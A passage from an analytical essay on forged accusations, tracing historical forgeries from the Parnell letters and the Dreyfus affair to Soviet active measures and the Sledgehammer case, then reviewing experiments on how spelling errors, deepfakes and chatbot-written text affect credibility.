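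The memos also had errors in their content. One, dated August 1973, described pressure from a colonel who had retired in March 1972. Another ordered Bush to take a medical examination by a date that fell on a weekend when, according to a former pilot in the unit, the base was closed.

CBS admitted within two weeks that it could not verify the memos, and Bush won the election. An outside panel reported in January 2005, and its document examiner concluded that the memos had been produced on a computer. This is about as well as exposure ever worked, because the flaw was visible to anyone who knew what to look for, copies were public, and millions of people had a motive to study them.

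Yet the flaw did not keep the memos off the air. TV Technology's *CBS News violated its own principles in Bush guard service story* recounts the panel's finding that no examiner had authenticated any of the memos. The programme had told viewers that an expert had done so, when he had vouched only for one signature. PBS (2005) reported that the panel partly blamed "great deference" to a respected producer and the news anchor. Goodale (2005), in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather*, criticised the panel's work and still called the memos only "allegedly forged".

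Killian's former secretary said that the memos were fakes but that what they described was accurate. If she was right, they were like the chat log that Pike forges after a real demand by telephone, and exposing them did not settle what Bush had done in the Guard.

### "Hesitency"

Charles Stewart Parnell led the Irish party in the British Parliament that sought self-government for Ireland. In April 1887 The Times of London printed a facsimile of a letter signed with Parnell's name. The letter excused the murder of Thomas Burke, one of two senior officials whom assassins had stabbed to death in Dublin's Phoenix Park in 1882. The House of Commons was debating a new crime bill for Ireland the day the letter appeared, and Parnell denounced it as a forgery that same day. The newspaper had paid £1,780 for the letter, which came from Richard Pigott, a journalist who was also a blackmailer.

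One of the incriminating letters spelled "hesitancy" as "hesitency". Patrick Egan, an associate of Parnell's who had letters from Pigott, recognised the misspelling as Pigott's and told Parnell who the forger was.

Parliament set up a commission of judges, and in February 1889 Parnell's barrister, Charles Russell, cross-examined Pigott. Russell began by asking him to write down some words. According to Frank McNally's *Under a bad spell* in The Irish Times, Russell added "hesitancy" as if it were an afterthought and asked for a small "h", which drew Pigott's attention away from the end of the word. Pigott misspelled the word as "hesitency".

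Pigott's excuse was that he had heard so much talk about the misspelling that it had got into his brain. According to a cabled report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, the reply was that he had spelled the word the same way in June 1881, about five years before the date he gave for first seeing the disputed letter.

The misspelling of "hesitancy" was strong evidence because it matched a particular suspect's habit, and because someone who owned samples of that suspect's writing happened to read the letter. Plenty of educated people misspell the word, and Parnell could have been one of them, so a reader without those samples, such as an editor at The Times, could have noticed the error and learned almost nothing from it.

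Pigott's spelling was only part of the evidence against him. According to another cable in Papers Past, whole passages of the forged letters were identical to passages in genuine letters that Egan and Parnell had sent him in 1881. Pigott had also written to the Archbishop of Dublin about the revelations before The Times published them. Russell got him to swear that he had known nothing in advance, then produced the correspondence. Pigott confessed to the publisher Henry Labouchère, fled to Madrid and shot himself when the police arrived.

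The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the Attorney-General then withdrew the letters as "not genuine" and apologised on behalf of The Times. By then, Parnell had faced the accusation for 22 months. In their final report, summarised in Papers Past's *Times-Parnell Commission*, the judges declared the letter a forgery but found that Parnell's side had incited intimidation, so exposing the forgery did not clear his side of every accusation.

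### Two sheets of squared paper

In 1894 a French court-martial convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army captain, of treason, and the army imprisoned him on Devil's Island. Two years later Georges Picquart, the new head of army intelligence, discovered that the handwriting on the main exhibit belonged to another officer. Picquart's superiors did not want to reopen the case, and one of his subordinates, Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, gave them a reason not to by forging a letter that incriminated Dreyfus.

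The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Dreyfus Case* gives the text of the pencilled note Henry brought them at the end of October 1896. The note appeared to be from the Italian military attaché in Paris to a colleague. If anyone in Rome asked about Dreyfus, the writer would say "I never had any dealings with this Jew", and the colleague should say the same. Henry had anticipated doubts about the handwriting, so he also produced an earlier letter for comparison, in the same pencil and on the same kind of squared paper, which itself contained fraudulent additions.

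The generals accepted the note, or pretended to. When Picquart voiced doubts, General Gonse answered that he always believed what a minister told him. For most of the next two years the note worked mainly because sceptics could not see it. The war minister described it to a doubtful senator without showing it. In February 1898 a general quoted it at the libel trial of Émile Zola, the novelist who had accused the army of shielding the real traitor. Zola's lawyer demanded the original, the government refused to produce it, and the jury convicted Zola.

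In July a new war minister, Godefroy Cavaignac, read most of the note to the Chamber of Deputies, which voted unanimously to post the speech in every commune in France. Picquart wrote publicly that the note had every appearance of a forgery, and he was in prison within a week. The Italian ambassador had already protested about the note to the French foreign ministry, but nobody had told Cavaignac.

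The ministry itself exposed the forgery. Cavaignac ordered a review of the file to settle the remaining doubts, and in August an officer named Louis Cuignet, working by artificial light, noticed that the ruled lines on the note were not all the same colour. The heading and the lower part came from different sheets, one from 1894 and the other from 1896. The Spectator reported a few days later that investigators had also found the agent who usually delivered such papers, and that the agent had never handled this one. Henry denied everything, then confessed, and killed himself in his cell.

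The mismatched lines were on the paper for 22 months before anyone noticed them, and Dreyfus spent that time imprisoned on Devil's Island. They went unnoticed because they could be seen only under a lamp and because everyone with access to the note had reasons to want it to be genuine.

Dreyfus was not freed quickly after the forgery was exposed. The nationalist writer Charles Maurras argued that Henry had acted as a patriot by forging a public substitute for real proofs that were too dangerous to reveal, and many nationalists adopted this theory. A second court-martial convicted Dreyfus in September 1899. The president pardoned him that month, but France's highest court did not clear him until 1906.

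### A typeface from the future

The Turkish case known as Sledgehammer is the strongest counterexample to the idea that forgers' mistakes protect the people they accuse. In 2010 the newspaper Taraf published what it described as the army's 2003 plans for a coup against the new Islamist government. The economist Dani Rodrik, whose father-in-law, General Çetin Doğan, was the alleged ringleader, writes in *Plot Against the Generals* that the documents included plans to bomb an Istanbul mosque and stage the shooting-down of a Turkish jet, as well as lists of politicians and journalists to detain. The evidence was mostly computer files on CDs, which a reporter had received in a suitcase.

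The main file looked well made at first. Rodrik (2012) explains in *Did Microsoft steal its fonts from the Turkish army?* that its text was in Arial and its format was Word 97, both common in 2003. Forensic experts then opened it with a hex editor, which shows everything in a file, including the parts a word processor hides, and found the name Calibri. Microsoft introduced that typeface with Office 2007 and first released it to the public in mid-2006. Somebody had evidently worked on the file in Office 2007 and then saved it in the Word 97 format.

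*Operation Sledgehammer Defendants v. Government of Turkey* (2012), a petition to the United Nations, reported similar remnants of Office 2007 in the incriminating documents and concluded that the two CDs holding them could not be older than mid-2006. Al-Monitor (2014) reported that the files also mentioned dozens of institutions that did not exist in 2003. Rodrik and the defendants were hardly neutral, but these points do not depend on anyone's good faith, since anyone can check, for example, when Microsoft released a typeface.

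In 2012 the court nevertheless sent about 300 of the 365 defendants to prison. A defence lawyer told Al-Monitor that the judges had refused to consider the findings. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Turkey's landmark coup case was fake, court says*, the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously in June 2014 that the handling of the digital data and the defendants' testimony had violated their rights. The prisoners were freed only after this ruling, and a retrial began in November. Experts then found more fabrication, including notes on two CDs that looked handwritten but were produced by a machine.

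VOA reported that all 236 officers in that retrial were acquitted in 2015, and JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015) reported that another 62 were acquitted a week later. The acquittals came more than five years after Taraf's story. Turkish Minute later reported that an appeals court had overturned seven acquittals based on voice recordings, a different kind of evidence from the files.

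The forger in this case would have gained little from better tools, because a court convicted hundreds of people even though the files contained the name of a typeface three years newer than their supposed date.

### What decided each case

| Case | Sign that raised doubts | What settled it | Time taken | What a forger could do about the sign today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush memos | Technical trace: letter spacing | The same trace, with content errors in support | Two weeks | Ask for the look of a 1972 typewriter, though exact letter widths may still be wrong |
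| Parnell letters | Surface fault: "hesitency" | Pigott's own correspondence, then a confession | 22 months | Run the text through any chatbot |
| Henry forgery | The convenient wording, and a protest from Italy | Technical trace: mismatched paper, then a confession | 22 months | Send a picture, so that there is no paper to examine |
| Sledgehammer files | Technical trace and content errors | The same signs, after a higher court intervened | Five years | Look up which institutions existed in 2003, and take more care over hidden file data |

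Only the Parnell case depended on a surface fault in the narrow sense, and that fault mainly identified a suspect. The other three depended on technical traces that took specialist knowledge, physical access or special software to interpret. As the last column shows, current tools would help a forger avoid at least part of the problem in every row, though only Pigott's mistake would disappear without the forger having to think of it.

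All of these signs were present from the first day, but exposure had to wait for someone who could examine the forgery and was willing to act on what they found. Bush's defenders had copies of the memos immediately. Dreyfus's defenders never had the note, and the Turkish defendants had the files and the proof but could not get the court to listen.

### Faults in Soviet forgeries

Four famous scandals are a poor guide to ordinary forgery. Two American government reports cover a broader range of cases, in which the accused was the United States or one of its officials. The first, *Forgeries of U.S. Documents*, is a February 1982 manual by the International Communication Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. It is included in *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The second is the US State Department's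 *Soviet Active Measures* (1983). Both reports came from one side of a propaganda war, so their claims about who made each forgery deserve some caution, but they describe the forgeries' faults specifically enough to be useful.

Many of the faults were language mistakes. A supposed American military memo used the British spelling "manoeuvre". A letter from a New Orleans company referred to "competent bodies", a literal translation of a Russian euphemism for the security services. A memo supposedly signed by the Secretary of Commerce misspelled the Secretary's name. A fake press release called Brazil "Brazilia", as Russian does.

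Others were mistakes about procedure. The address on one memo was "APO 163", but all American army post offices had five-digit numbers. An envelope supposedly mailed from California to South Africa had a 20-cent stamp, which was not the correct international postage. A letter in the name of General Alexander Haig, NATO's commander, to the alliance's Secretary General began "Dear Joseph", but Haig always wrote "Dear Joe".

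A chatbot or a web search could now catch "manoeuvre" and the faulty postal address, but probably not "Dear Joseph".

The State Department grouped its warning signs under eight headings: how the document surfaced, its covering letter, format, language, news value, timing, the use of photocopies, and content. Only format and language chiefly concern mistakes in producing the document, while the rest concern the circumstances. Forgeries tended to arrive by post with no return address, along with a letter whose author claimed to be too frightened to sign it. They often bore an exaggerated security classification to interest journalists, and they turned up at convenient moments, as the Commerce memo did just before an economic summit in 1982. They also avoided specific allegations that somebody could disprove. Better writing software does not change any of this, although a truthful informant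 may also be frightened, stay anonymous, and rush to release a document before a summit.

Photocopying made it easy for a forger to paste a real signature and letterhead onto an invented text, and it kept the original away from examiners. According to the 1982 manual, the copies were often blurred or not full size, which helped the forger by hiding the joins. CBS, too, had only copies of the Killian memos, and a cropped screenshot does much the same for Pike.

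When forgers reused real letterheads, their victims could sometimes prove the forgery. *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "Forgeries from Moscow" describes how a Czechoslovak diplomat asked an American information official for a copy of an ordinary letter. The official secretly marked the copy before handing it over. Two news organisations later received, anonymously by post, a letter in the official's name that described a plan to exaggerate the deaths at Chernobyl. The forger had replaced the text but kept the letterhead and signature, along with the official's marks. Because the marks showed where the letterhead and signature had come from, they would have exposed even an otherwise flawless forgery.

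### How much work a forgery took

According to the 1982 manual, most major forgeries required months of intensive effort, though one recent forgery, of a classified State Department cable, took two weeks. The manual conceded that even experts sometimes had difficulty detecting forgeries by technical criteria or format alone. It reproduced one forgery whose only giveaways were a wrong expiry date, a wrong country code for the Netherlands, a missing classification symbol on a paragraph, and outdated instructions for lowering its classification.

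The State Department was more confident a year later, and said that expert analysis could expose even the best forgeries. That claim seems hard to test, because a forgery that had fooled every expert would not have been on the department's list. The manual's own advice relied less on laboratories. It was for embassy press officers to get help and to ask whether a document contradicted actual American policy.

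Confidential guidance sent with the manual also told officers who suspected a forgery to say that the document didn't "feel" right and ask the journalist for time. They were not to point out too many specific faults, because each one revealed would help the Soviets improve their next attempt. But a journalist who hears a government deny an embarrassing document has good reason to ask for details, since a guilty government would also ask to be trusted. The State Department published many such details the following year, so officials evidently did not always think secrecy was worthwhile. The worry was still reasonable, because a forger who has read that American army post offices use five digits can avoid getting that detail wrong.

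### Crude forgeries that worked

The manual's annex describes the form of ten forgeries and what became of each, which allows a rough comparison.

| Forgery | Faults noted in the annex | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Army Field Manual FM 30-31B | Fuzzy photocopy; the main text adds that its secrecy level was wrong | Press in more than 20 countries |
| State Department airgram (a written dispatch) on bribing Europeans | Barely legible copies, uncapitalised titles, odd punctuation | Soviet news agency spread the charge |
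| Speech by President Carter criticising Greece | Poor reproduction, many errors of English | Two Athens newspapers printed it |
| Interview with Vice President Mondale | Misspellings, typing errors, bad grammar | No press pickup |
| Memo by the US ambassador to Egypt | Official form filled in with errors | Egyptian inquiry, no press coverage |
| US war plans for Europe | None | First appeared in a Norwegian magazine, then resurfaced for years |
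| Letter by NATO's Secretary General about journalists | None | Belgian and Dutch newspapers ran it |
| Embassy letter about infant deaths in Naples | None | Two Italian newspapers ran it |
| Air Force letter about arms for Zaire | None | Belgian government grew suspicious, never published |
| Telegram favouring Turkey over Greece | None | Raised in the Greek parliament, no press pickup |

Three of the five visibly faulty forgeries (the first five rows) spread through the press, and so did three of the five with no noted faults (the last five). These ten cases cannot establish a rate, because an agency picked them as illustrations, and the annex may have left out some faults. But if crude work had reliably stopped forgeries, fewer of the faulty ones should have spread than of the others.

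The US government considered the airgram a successful forgery despite its many discrepancies. London's Sunday Times reported in 1976 that the bribery charge rested on a forgery. The Soviet news agency TASS then reported the newspaper's story but left out the forgery.

To explain results like these, the State Department argued that a forgery's effectiveness "often depends as much on the recipient's mental predisposition" as on the forger's skill. Readers who already believed that Washington was plotting against them did not examine documents that seemed to confirm it. Intended readers also missed some faults. The department acknowledged that a Greek or Italian editor reading English as a second language would not have noticed anything wrong with "manoeuvre". The faults were most obvious to American officials, who already knew they had not written the documents.

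The department gave no measurements for "as much", and its diagnosis suited a government that preferred to blame prejudice for suspicion of its motives. The older cases still fit the diagnosis reasonably well. The Times was campaigning against Parnell when it bought the letters from Pigott despite his bad reputation, and French generals had staked their careers on Dreyfus's guilt.

Predisposition could also work against a forgery. The State Department observed that many forgeries aimed at the media were either never published uncritically or published that way only by openly pro-communist outlets. An Athens daily that received a forged letter about a Greek coup published a story doubting it, but the forger lost very little by failing.

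### Forgeries that survived exposure

FM 30-31B claimed to be a secret supplement to a real US Army field manual. It instructed American intelligence officers to interfere in friendly countries' affairs and use extreme left-wing groups there. A Turkish newspaper first mentioned it in March 1975. The next year somebody pinned a photocopy to a noticeboard at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, where it attracted little attention.

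In 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped and murdered the politician Aldo Moro. Two Spanish publications printed the manual that September, and Soviet propagandists used it to link Washington to the murder. By early 1982 the manual, or articles about it, had appeared in the press of more than 20 countries. A government-affiliated newspaper in Malta was among the latest. According to the State Department, the attempt to circulate the manual in the Philippines had already exposed it, so it spread mostly after it was known to be false.

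The war plans circulated even longer. A Norwegian magazine first published them in 1967, and critics denounced them at the time. The State Department counted more than 20 later appearances. In September 1982, three Finnish doctors with no known communist connections wrote to their country's largest newspaper as if the plans were authentic. That December, the plans prompted questions in the city council of Graz, Austria. They may have kept circulating partly because the forgers had mixed altered pages with genuine but outdated plans that a convicted American spy had passed to Moscow, which made a flat denial difficult.

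One reason forgeries survived exposure is that each newspaper could cite the previous one instead of the document. After a few rounds, readers were too far removed from the original to notice its faults. The forged NATO letter about journalists spread this way in 1978. NATO disowned it at once, and a specialist newsletter printed the denial in June. A Belgian weekly published the letter in July without mentioning the denial, and a Dutch newspaper repeated the Belgian article in August. A forgery that spreads this way only has to convince the first editor. State-run smear campaigns still rely on this kind of repetition.

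An exposure also has to reach and convince the people who saw the accusation. When the African affairs weekly Jeune Afrique learned that a letter it had printed about fighter jets for South Africa was probably fake, it published the manufacturer's denial but declined to say whether the letter or the denial was right. Readers who saw only the first article did not learn that the letter was disputed, and those who saw both had to decide for themselves which to believe.

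### The forgeries nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from forgeries that somebody caught, which makes forgers look more careless than they were. Suppose 100 forged accusations circulate, half of them crude and half clean, and that people eventually expose 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the clean ones. Historians would then know of 40 crude forgeries and 10 clean ones. They would conclude that four forgers in five gave themselves away by bad work, when the true share of crude forgeries was one half, and 40 clean ones would still be sitting in the files as genuine. (These figures, too, are made up.)

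The record also understates how often bad workmanship protected the accused, because a letter so clumsy that the first editor threw it away leaves no trace. The Mondale interview is on record only because an agency was collecting failed forgeries. The famous cases are therefore those that were good enough to convince somebody important but flawed enough to fail later.

The annual totals have the same weakness. The 1982 manual reports three or four detected forgeries of American documents a year from 1945 to 1975, and about twice as many after 1976. It attributes the increase to the Soviets forging more as relations worsened. That is plausible, but detections would also rise if a government started looking harder for forgeries.

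Private accusations are probably the largest gap in the record. The State Department noted that some forgeries were meant only for a few leaders, and that the supposed author often got no chance to respond. The letter about arms for Zaire was sent privately to members of the Belgian cabinet, and it came to light because their government asked Washington about it. If the ministers had believed the letter and said nothing, researchers would not know about it.

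Forgers' own records would help show how often forgeries were exposed, because they list the successes along with the failures. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who defected in 1968, described how forged documents were prepared. If a forger's archive listed 40 forgeries and outsiders had exposed 10 of them, the detection rate would be 25%. Without such a list, the rate cannot be calculated, because the total number of forgeries is unknown.

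The accused in the best-known cases also had unusual power or support. Parnell had a parliamentary party and one of the best barristers of the age. Bush was president. Dreyfus had a persistent brother and the support of the most famous novelist in France, and the Turkish generals had help from foreign forensic experts and an economist in the family. Even so, three of those four cases took between 22 months and five years. A hospital buyer accused in a forged letter in 1985 would have had none of this help, and might have lost the job because nobody examined the letter's many mistakes.

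## Experiments on whether polish makes a claim more believable

Historical cases cannot show how much more harm a cleaner forgery would have done, because each forgery exists in only one version. An experimenter can write the same claim twice, once cleanly and once sloppily, and show each version to a randomly assigned group. If one group believes the claim more than the other, by a larger margin than chance would produce, the difference in polish is the reason.

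### Spelling, capitals and arithmetic

The most precise measurements come from research on medical advice. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, asked 301 people in Britain to rate short forum posts about multiple sclerosis. Each post had four versions: clean, with five misspellings, with five words or phrases in capitals, and with both. The misspellings were obvious, such as "pisitive" and "theere". Participants rated nine posts each, never saw two versions of the same post, and did not know the experiment was about spelling.

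Misspellings lowered readers' trust in a post by 8.86 points on a scale from 0 to 100, capitals by 6.41, and the two together by 14.33. The two effects roughly added together, so readers did not dismiss a post at the first sign of carelessness. Content had a larger effect, separating the most and least trusted posts by about 27 points, nearly twice the drop from both kinds of error combined.

Five misspellings in under a hundred words is a lot. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 100 participants, found that each additional mistake reduced trust by about the same amount. At the 2020 rate, each misspelling lowers the trust rating by a little under two points. Pike would gain almost nothing by having a chatbot fix one slip in the log, but could gain a fair amount by having it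 rewrite a page of bad Dutch. These results don't show how many readers would change their minds, since participants gave slider ratings rather than verdicts.

Experiments with other kinds of text mostly agree. According to NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles*, the media researchers Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach found that grammatical errors can lower readers' opinion of a news story's quality and credibility, depending on how many there are. In *The Effect of Types of Language Mistakes on the Persuasiveness*, 325 people read Facebook posts that were identical except for their mistakes, and thought worse of the writer when a post contained mistakes. Readers' opinion of the writer is probably more relevant to accusations, because whether they believe one often depends on whether they trust the accuser.

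A mistake makes a claim less believable only if readers notice it, and they miss many. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman tested 300 readers on articles that varied in their numbers and arithmetic errors. Several had trouble recalling or recognising the errors. Readers who thought they had seen an error rated the article and its source lower, whether or not the article contained one. A truthful accuser can therefore lose credibility over a mistake that readers only imagined, although people who already distrusted an article may have been quicker to imagine one.

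Gramacho's *If you make a mistake, fix it* found a much smaller effect in Brazil. Readers saw health news that appeared to come either from G1, a well-known news site, or from a WhatsApp message. They trusted the same text more when it carried G1's name. Grammatical errors generally made no difference, except that readers of the G1 version trusted a corrected text more than one with serious errors. Perhaps people expect clean prose from a news site but not on WhatsApp. If so, mistakes would reduce the credibility of a forged letter from the hospital's lawyers more than that of a forged chat.

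### Flaws in a video

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, ran three similar video experiments, each with 333 to 365 Americans. They filmed an unknown actor giving a short lecture on viruses, a topic they expected few viewers to feel strongly about. In the first experiment, a ghostly second image over the picture lowered the lecture's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second, they tried a fainter ghost image, an echo on the voice, and a one-second delay between picture and sound. None of these made the lecture significantly less credible than the unaltered recording.

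In the third experiment, AI tools from 2023 replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. Only the version with both replaced scored significantly lower for credibility than the real recording (5.64 against 6.18). Fifty-four percent of its viewers said that somebody had digitally altered the video, but so did 14% of those who saw the real one.

A fake that most of its viewers suspected therefore lost only about half a point, so a flawless version could have scored only about half a point higher. The lecture was accurate and uncontroversial, though, which presumably kept its scores high. Viewers have more reason to examine the mouth movements in a video of a colleague confessing to a crime than in a lecture about measles, so flaws may make an accusation lose more credibility.

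### One scandal in several formats

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested invented scandals about US senator Elizabeth Warren. They scripted embarrassing remarks and hired a professional Warren impersonator to perform them. In autumn 2020, a representative sample of 5,724 Americans took part. Some scrolled through a feed of real news stories that also contained a scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text headline. Others saw a comedy sketch that made the impersonation obvious.

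Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives the published figures. Nieman Lab used an earlier draft and reported slightly different figures, along with one for the sketch.

| Experiment and measure | Text | Audio | Deepfake video | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren scandal, published figures: share deceived | 42% | 44% | 42% | – |
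| Warren scandal, earlier draft: share who thought it more likely real | 43% | 48% | 47% | 30% (open impersonation) |
| Irish scandals: share who "remembered" the invented event | 6% | 14% | 14% | 25% (deepfake from a paid service) |

The sketch is the closest thing in the Warren experiment to a crude forgery, and the deepfake beat it by 17 points. But viewers could see that the sketch was a performance, whereas a crude forgery is meant to pass as real, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with workmanship. The headline is a more useful comparison. It had no face or voice to get wrong, and it convinced about as many people as the video. This suggests that polish mainly removes reasons for doubt and adds little belief of its own. The fakes also had flaws. Nieman Lab noticed wrong typefaces and odd spacing in the news banners on some of the study's clips.

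Generators have improved a great deal since 2020. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year student to make political deepfakes quickly with tools that anyone could find online, then tested the deepfakes on 443 people. Hedrih (2025) gives the details in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The targets were Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, the opposition leader. The last row of the table shows how many people claimed to remember the invented events.

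The higher figure for the paid service looks like good evidence that quality matters, but the voting results don't fit so well. Hedrih reports that willingness to vote for Harris fell by 23% after the paid video and by 31% after the audio alone, while the stories about McDonald had no effect on votes. Murphy and colleagues, who mention falls of up to 20% in their abstract, concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

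In both experiments, the text took the form of a news item, so readers could assume that some outlet stood behind the story. Pike's word has no such backing, so the experiments don't show that simply telling the director about the bribe would work as well as the forgery. Neither experiment compared well-written text with badly written text.

### A fake confession and a fake witness

One recent experiment closely resembles Halloran's situation. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. One version was a real recording of an actor. Another was a deepfake with a different man's face swapped in. In a third, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

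Viewers rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). Among those who received no warning, the average was 2.18 for the real video and 2.14 for the deepfake, compared with −0.29 for the version with the noise. Each group had fewer than 50 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest difference between the real video and the deepfake. But a later experiment, with a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, gave a similar result. Among viewers who received no warning, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake and 83.3% of those who saw the real recording believed the confession because of the video.

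In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a competent deepfake was about as incriminating as a genuine recording. They did not make a bad deepfake for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from its quality.

In the bribery experiment, a warning that this video was a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating to 0.62, still above the rating for the version with the noise. Of the 47 people who had received some kind of warning and agreed that the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. The official and the bribe were fictional too, so some participants may reasonably have treated the video as part of the story, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But the problem may also affect real people. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American and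 Dutch adults, in which deepfakes hurt the reputations of real politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake accuser instead of a fake confession. In two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, people read about an invented hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-made video in which a woman says she saw a local politician at the wheel. Those who watched it thought the politician much more likely to be guilty than those who didn't. By itself this shows only that hearing an accusation affects belief, since the comparison group heard none.

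The researchers also gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, with the same script. They expected prejudice to make her less convincing with the Indian accent, but participants found her slightly more convincing and were less likely to think the video was fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners can hear flaws in artificial British speech more easily than in an accent they know less well. Their evidence for this is tentative. Among participants who had received no warning, those who suspected a fake tended to give lower guilt ratings when the accent was British, but the link was weak and not statistically significant when it was Indian. If this explanation is right, flaws in the artificial speech still gave some protection, but only to listeners who were familiar with the accent.

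In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction affected guilt ratings more than a warning that the video was fake. Even with both the warning and the bad reputation, the video kept about half of its effect.

### Readers who make no allowance for AI

None of these experiments used a complaint written by a chatbot, so the best evidence on how readers treat chatbot prose comes from other kinds of messages. In theory, readers should stop giving writers credit for polish once anyone can produce it without effort. Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*.

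In a November 2024 experiment, 647 Americans imagined receiving an e-mail from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had drafted all four messages, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had written the whole message, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, as is normal with e-mail. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness.

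Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score on which zero is roughly the overall average.

| What participants heard about the message | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People clearly minded when they knew a chatbot had written the message. Yet those who were told nothing about how it was written rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. They seem not to have lowered their ratings at all to account for possible AI use, although 46% of the sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

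Readers who were told that the message might or might not have come from a chatbot did allow for that possibility. Certainty that a chatbot wrote it lowered the score by 1.33, from 0.39 to −0.94, while uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. If these readers averaged the impressions they would have formed when certain either way, weighting each by how likely they thought it was, they behaved as if there was roughly a 19% chance that a chatbot wrote the message.

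The 19% guess may have been reasonable, although Zhu and Molnar regard it as too generous to Alex, given how many people use the tools. Participants reported using chatbots for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, and somebody who gets help with one message a fortnight still writes most of their messages alone. The result for people who heard nothing is much harder to defend, because any sensible guess is above zero.

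A hospital director who reads this way would go on trusting clean documents as much as before AI, however many forgeries were in circulation.

Everyone in this experiment read equally polished messages, so it cannot show how readers would have judged a rougher version. The spelling experiments did make that comparison, and their readers rated rough text lower. Together, the results suggest that a forger gains by having a chatbot tidy the evidence, at least when the reader has no reason to think about AI. This inference rests on thank-you notes and medical posts, though, and a director with someone's career at stake might think harder than a survey participant paid a dollar.

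Zhu and Molnar offer several possible reasons for the generosity. People may not yet have been fooled often enough to become suspicious, unlike the employers on the freelancing website. Readers may also feel that wrongly suspecting somebody of using AI is worse than being naive. Giving the writer the benefit of the doubt is harmless with a thank-you note, but with an accusation it favors the accuser and harms the accused.

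Telling readers that AI wrote something doesn't always change how much it persuades them. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, 92% of participants believed the label about who had written a policy message, but those who thought AI wrote it were persuaded as much as the others. Readers can judge a policy argument on its merits, but believing an accusation usually depends on trusting the person who makes it, so an accusation is probably more like Alex's e-mail.

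### Polish against prior belief

A sceptic could argue that polish matters very little, because people believe accusations against those they already dislike. The State Department said something similar about Soviet forgeries in 1983. The Warren experiment partly supports this view. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the invented scandals, and within each group the format made very little difference. When shown a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic.

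But polish can have an effect even when prejudice has a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sloppy chat log convinces 60% of Halloran's enemies and 10% of Halloran's friends, while a clean one convinces 70% and 20%. Dislike of Halloran then makes a difference of 50 percentage points and polish only 10, yet the clean log convinces one more reader in ten in each group.

To find the real figures, researchers would have to show a clean or sloppy version of the same accusation to people who like or dislike the accused. None of these experiments quite does that. Barari and colleagues recorded their participants' politics, but they mainly compared formats and didn't include a sloppy forgery. Murphy and colleagues used a different story for each of their two targets, so the damage to Harris could have come from the story or from people's opinions of him. Spearing and colleagues varied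 the accuser's reputation, but the accused was a fictional politician nobody had an opinion about.

The experiments on spelling and on the virus lecture best isolate the effect of polish, because they used subjects on which few people take sides. Their results therefore apply most directly to readers who have not made up their minds. A tidier log might make some difference to a director who barely knows Halloran, but one who has wanted Halloran gone for years might well act on a sloppy log.

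## Experiments on whether people and software can spot fakes

A director with no strong feelings about Halloran may want to know whether Pike's evidence is genuine, and could examine it closely or upload it to detection software. Researchers have tested both methods many times. *Can You Trust What You See?*, by a team at the University of Montréal, comes closest to a real dispute, as it uses the kind of photographs people offer as proof.

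### Pictures of damaged goods

The team collected 200 authentic photographs typical of consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and creased receipts. Six image generators then made 1,200 fakes with similar content from descriptions of these photographs. Finally, 136 adults without forensic training each labeled 20 pictures, half of them authentic, as "real", "synthetic" or "unsure".

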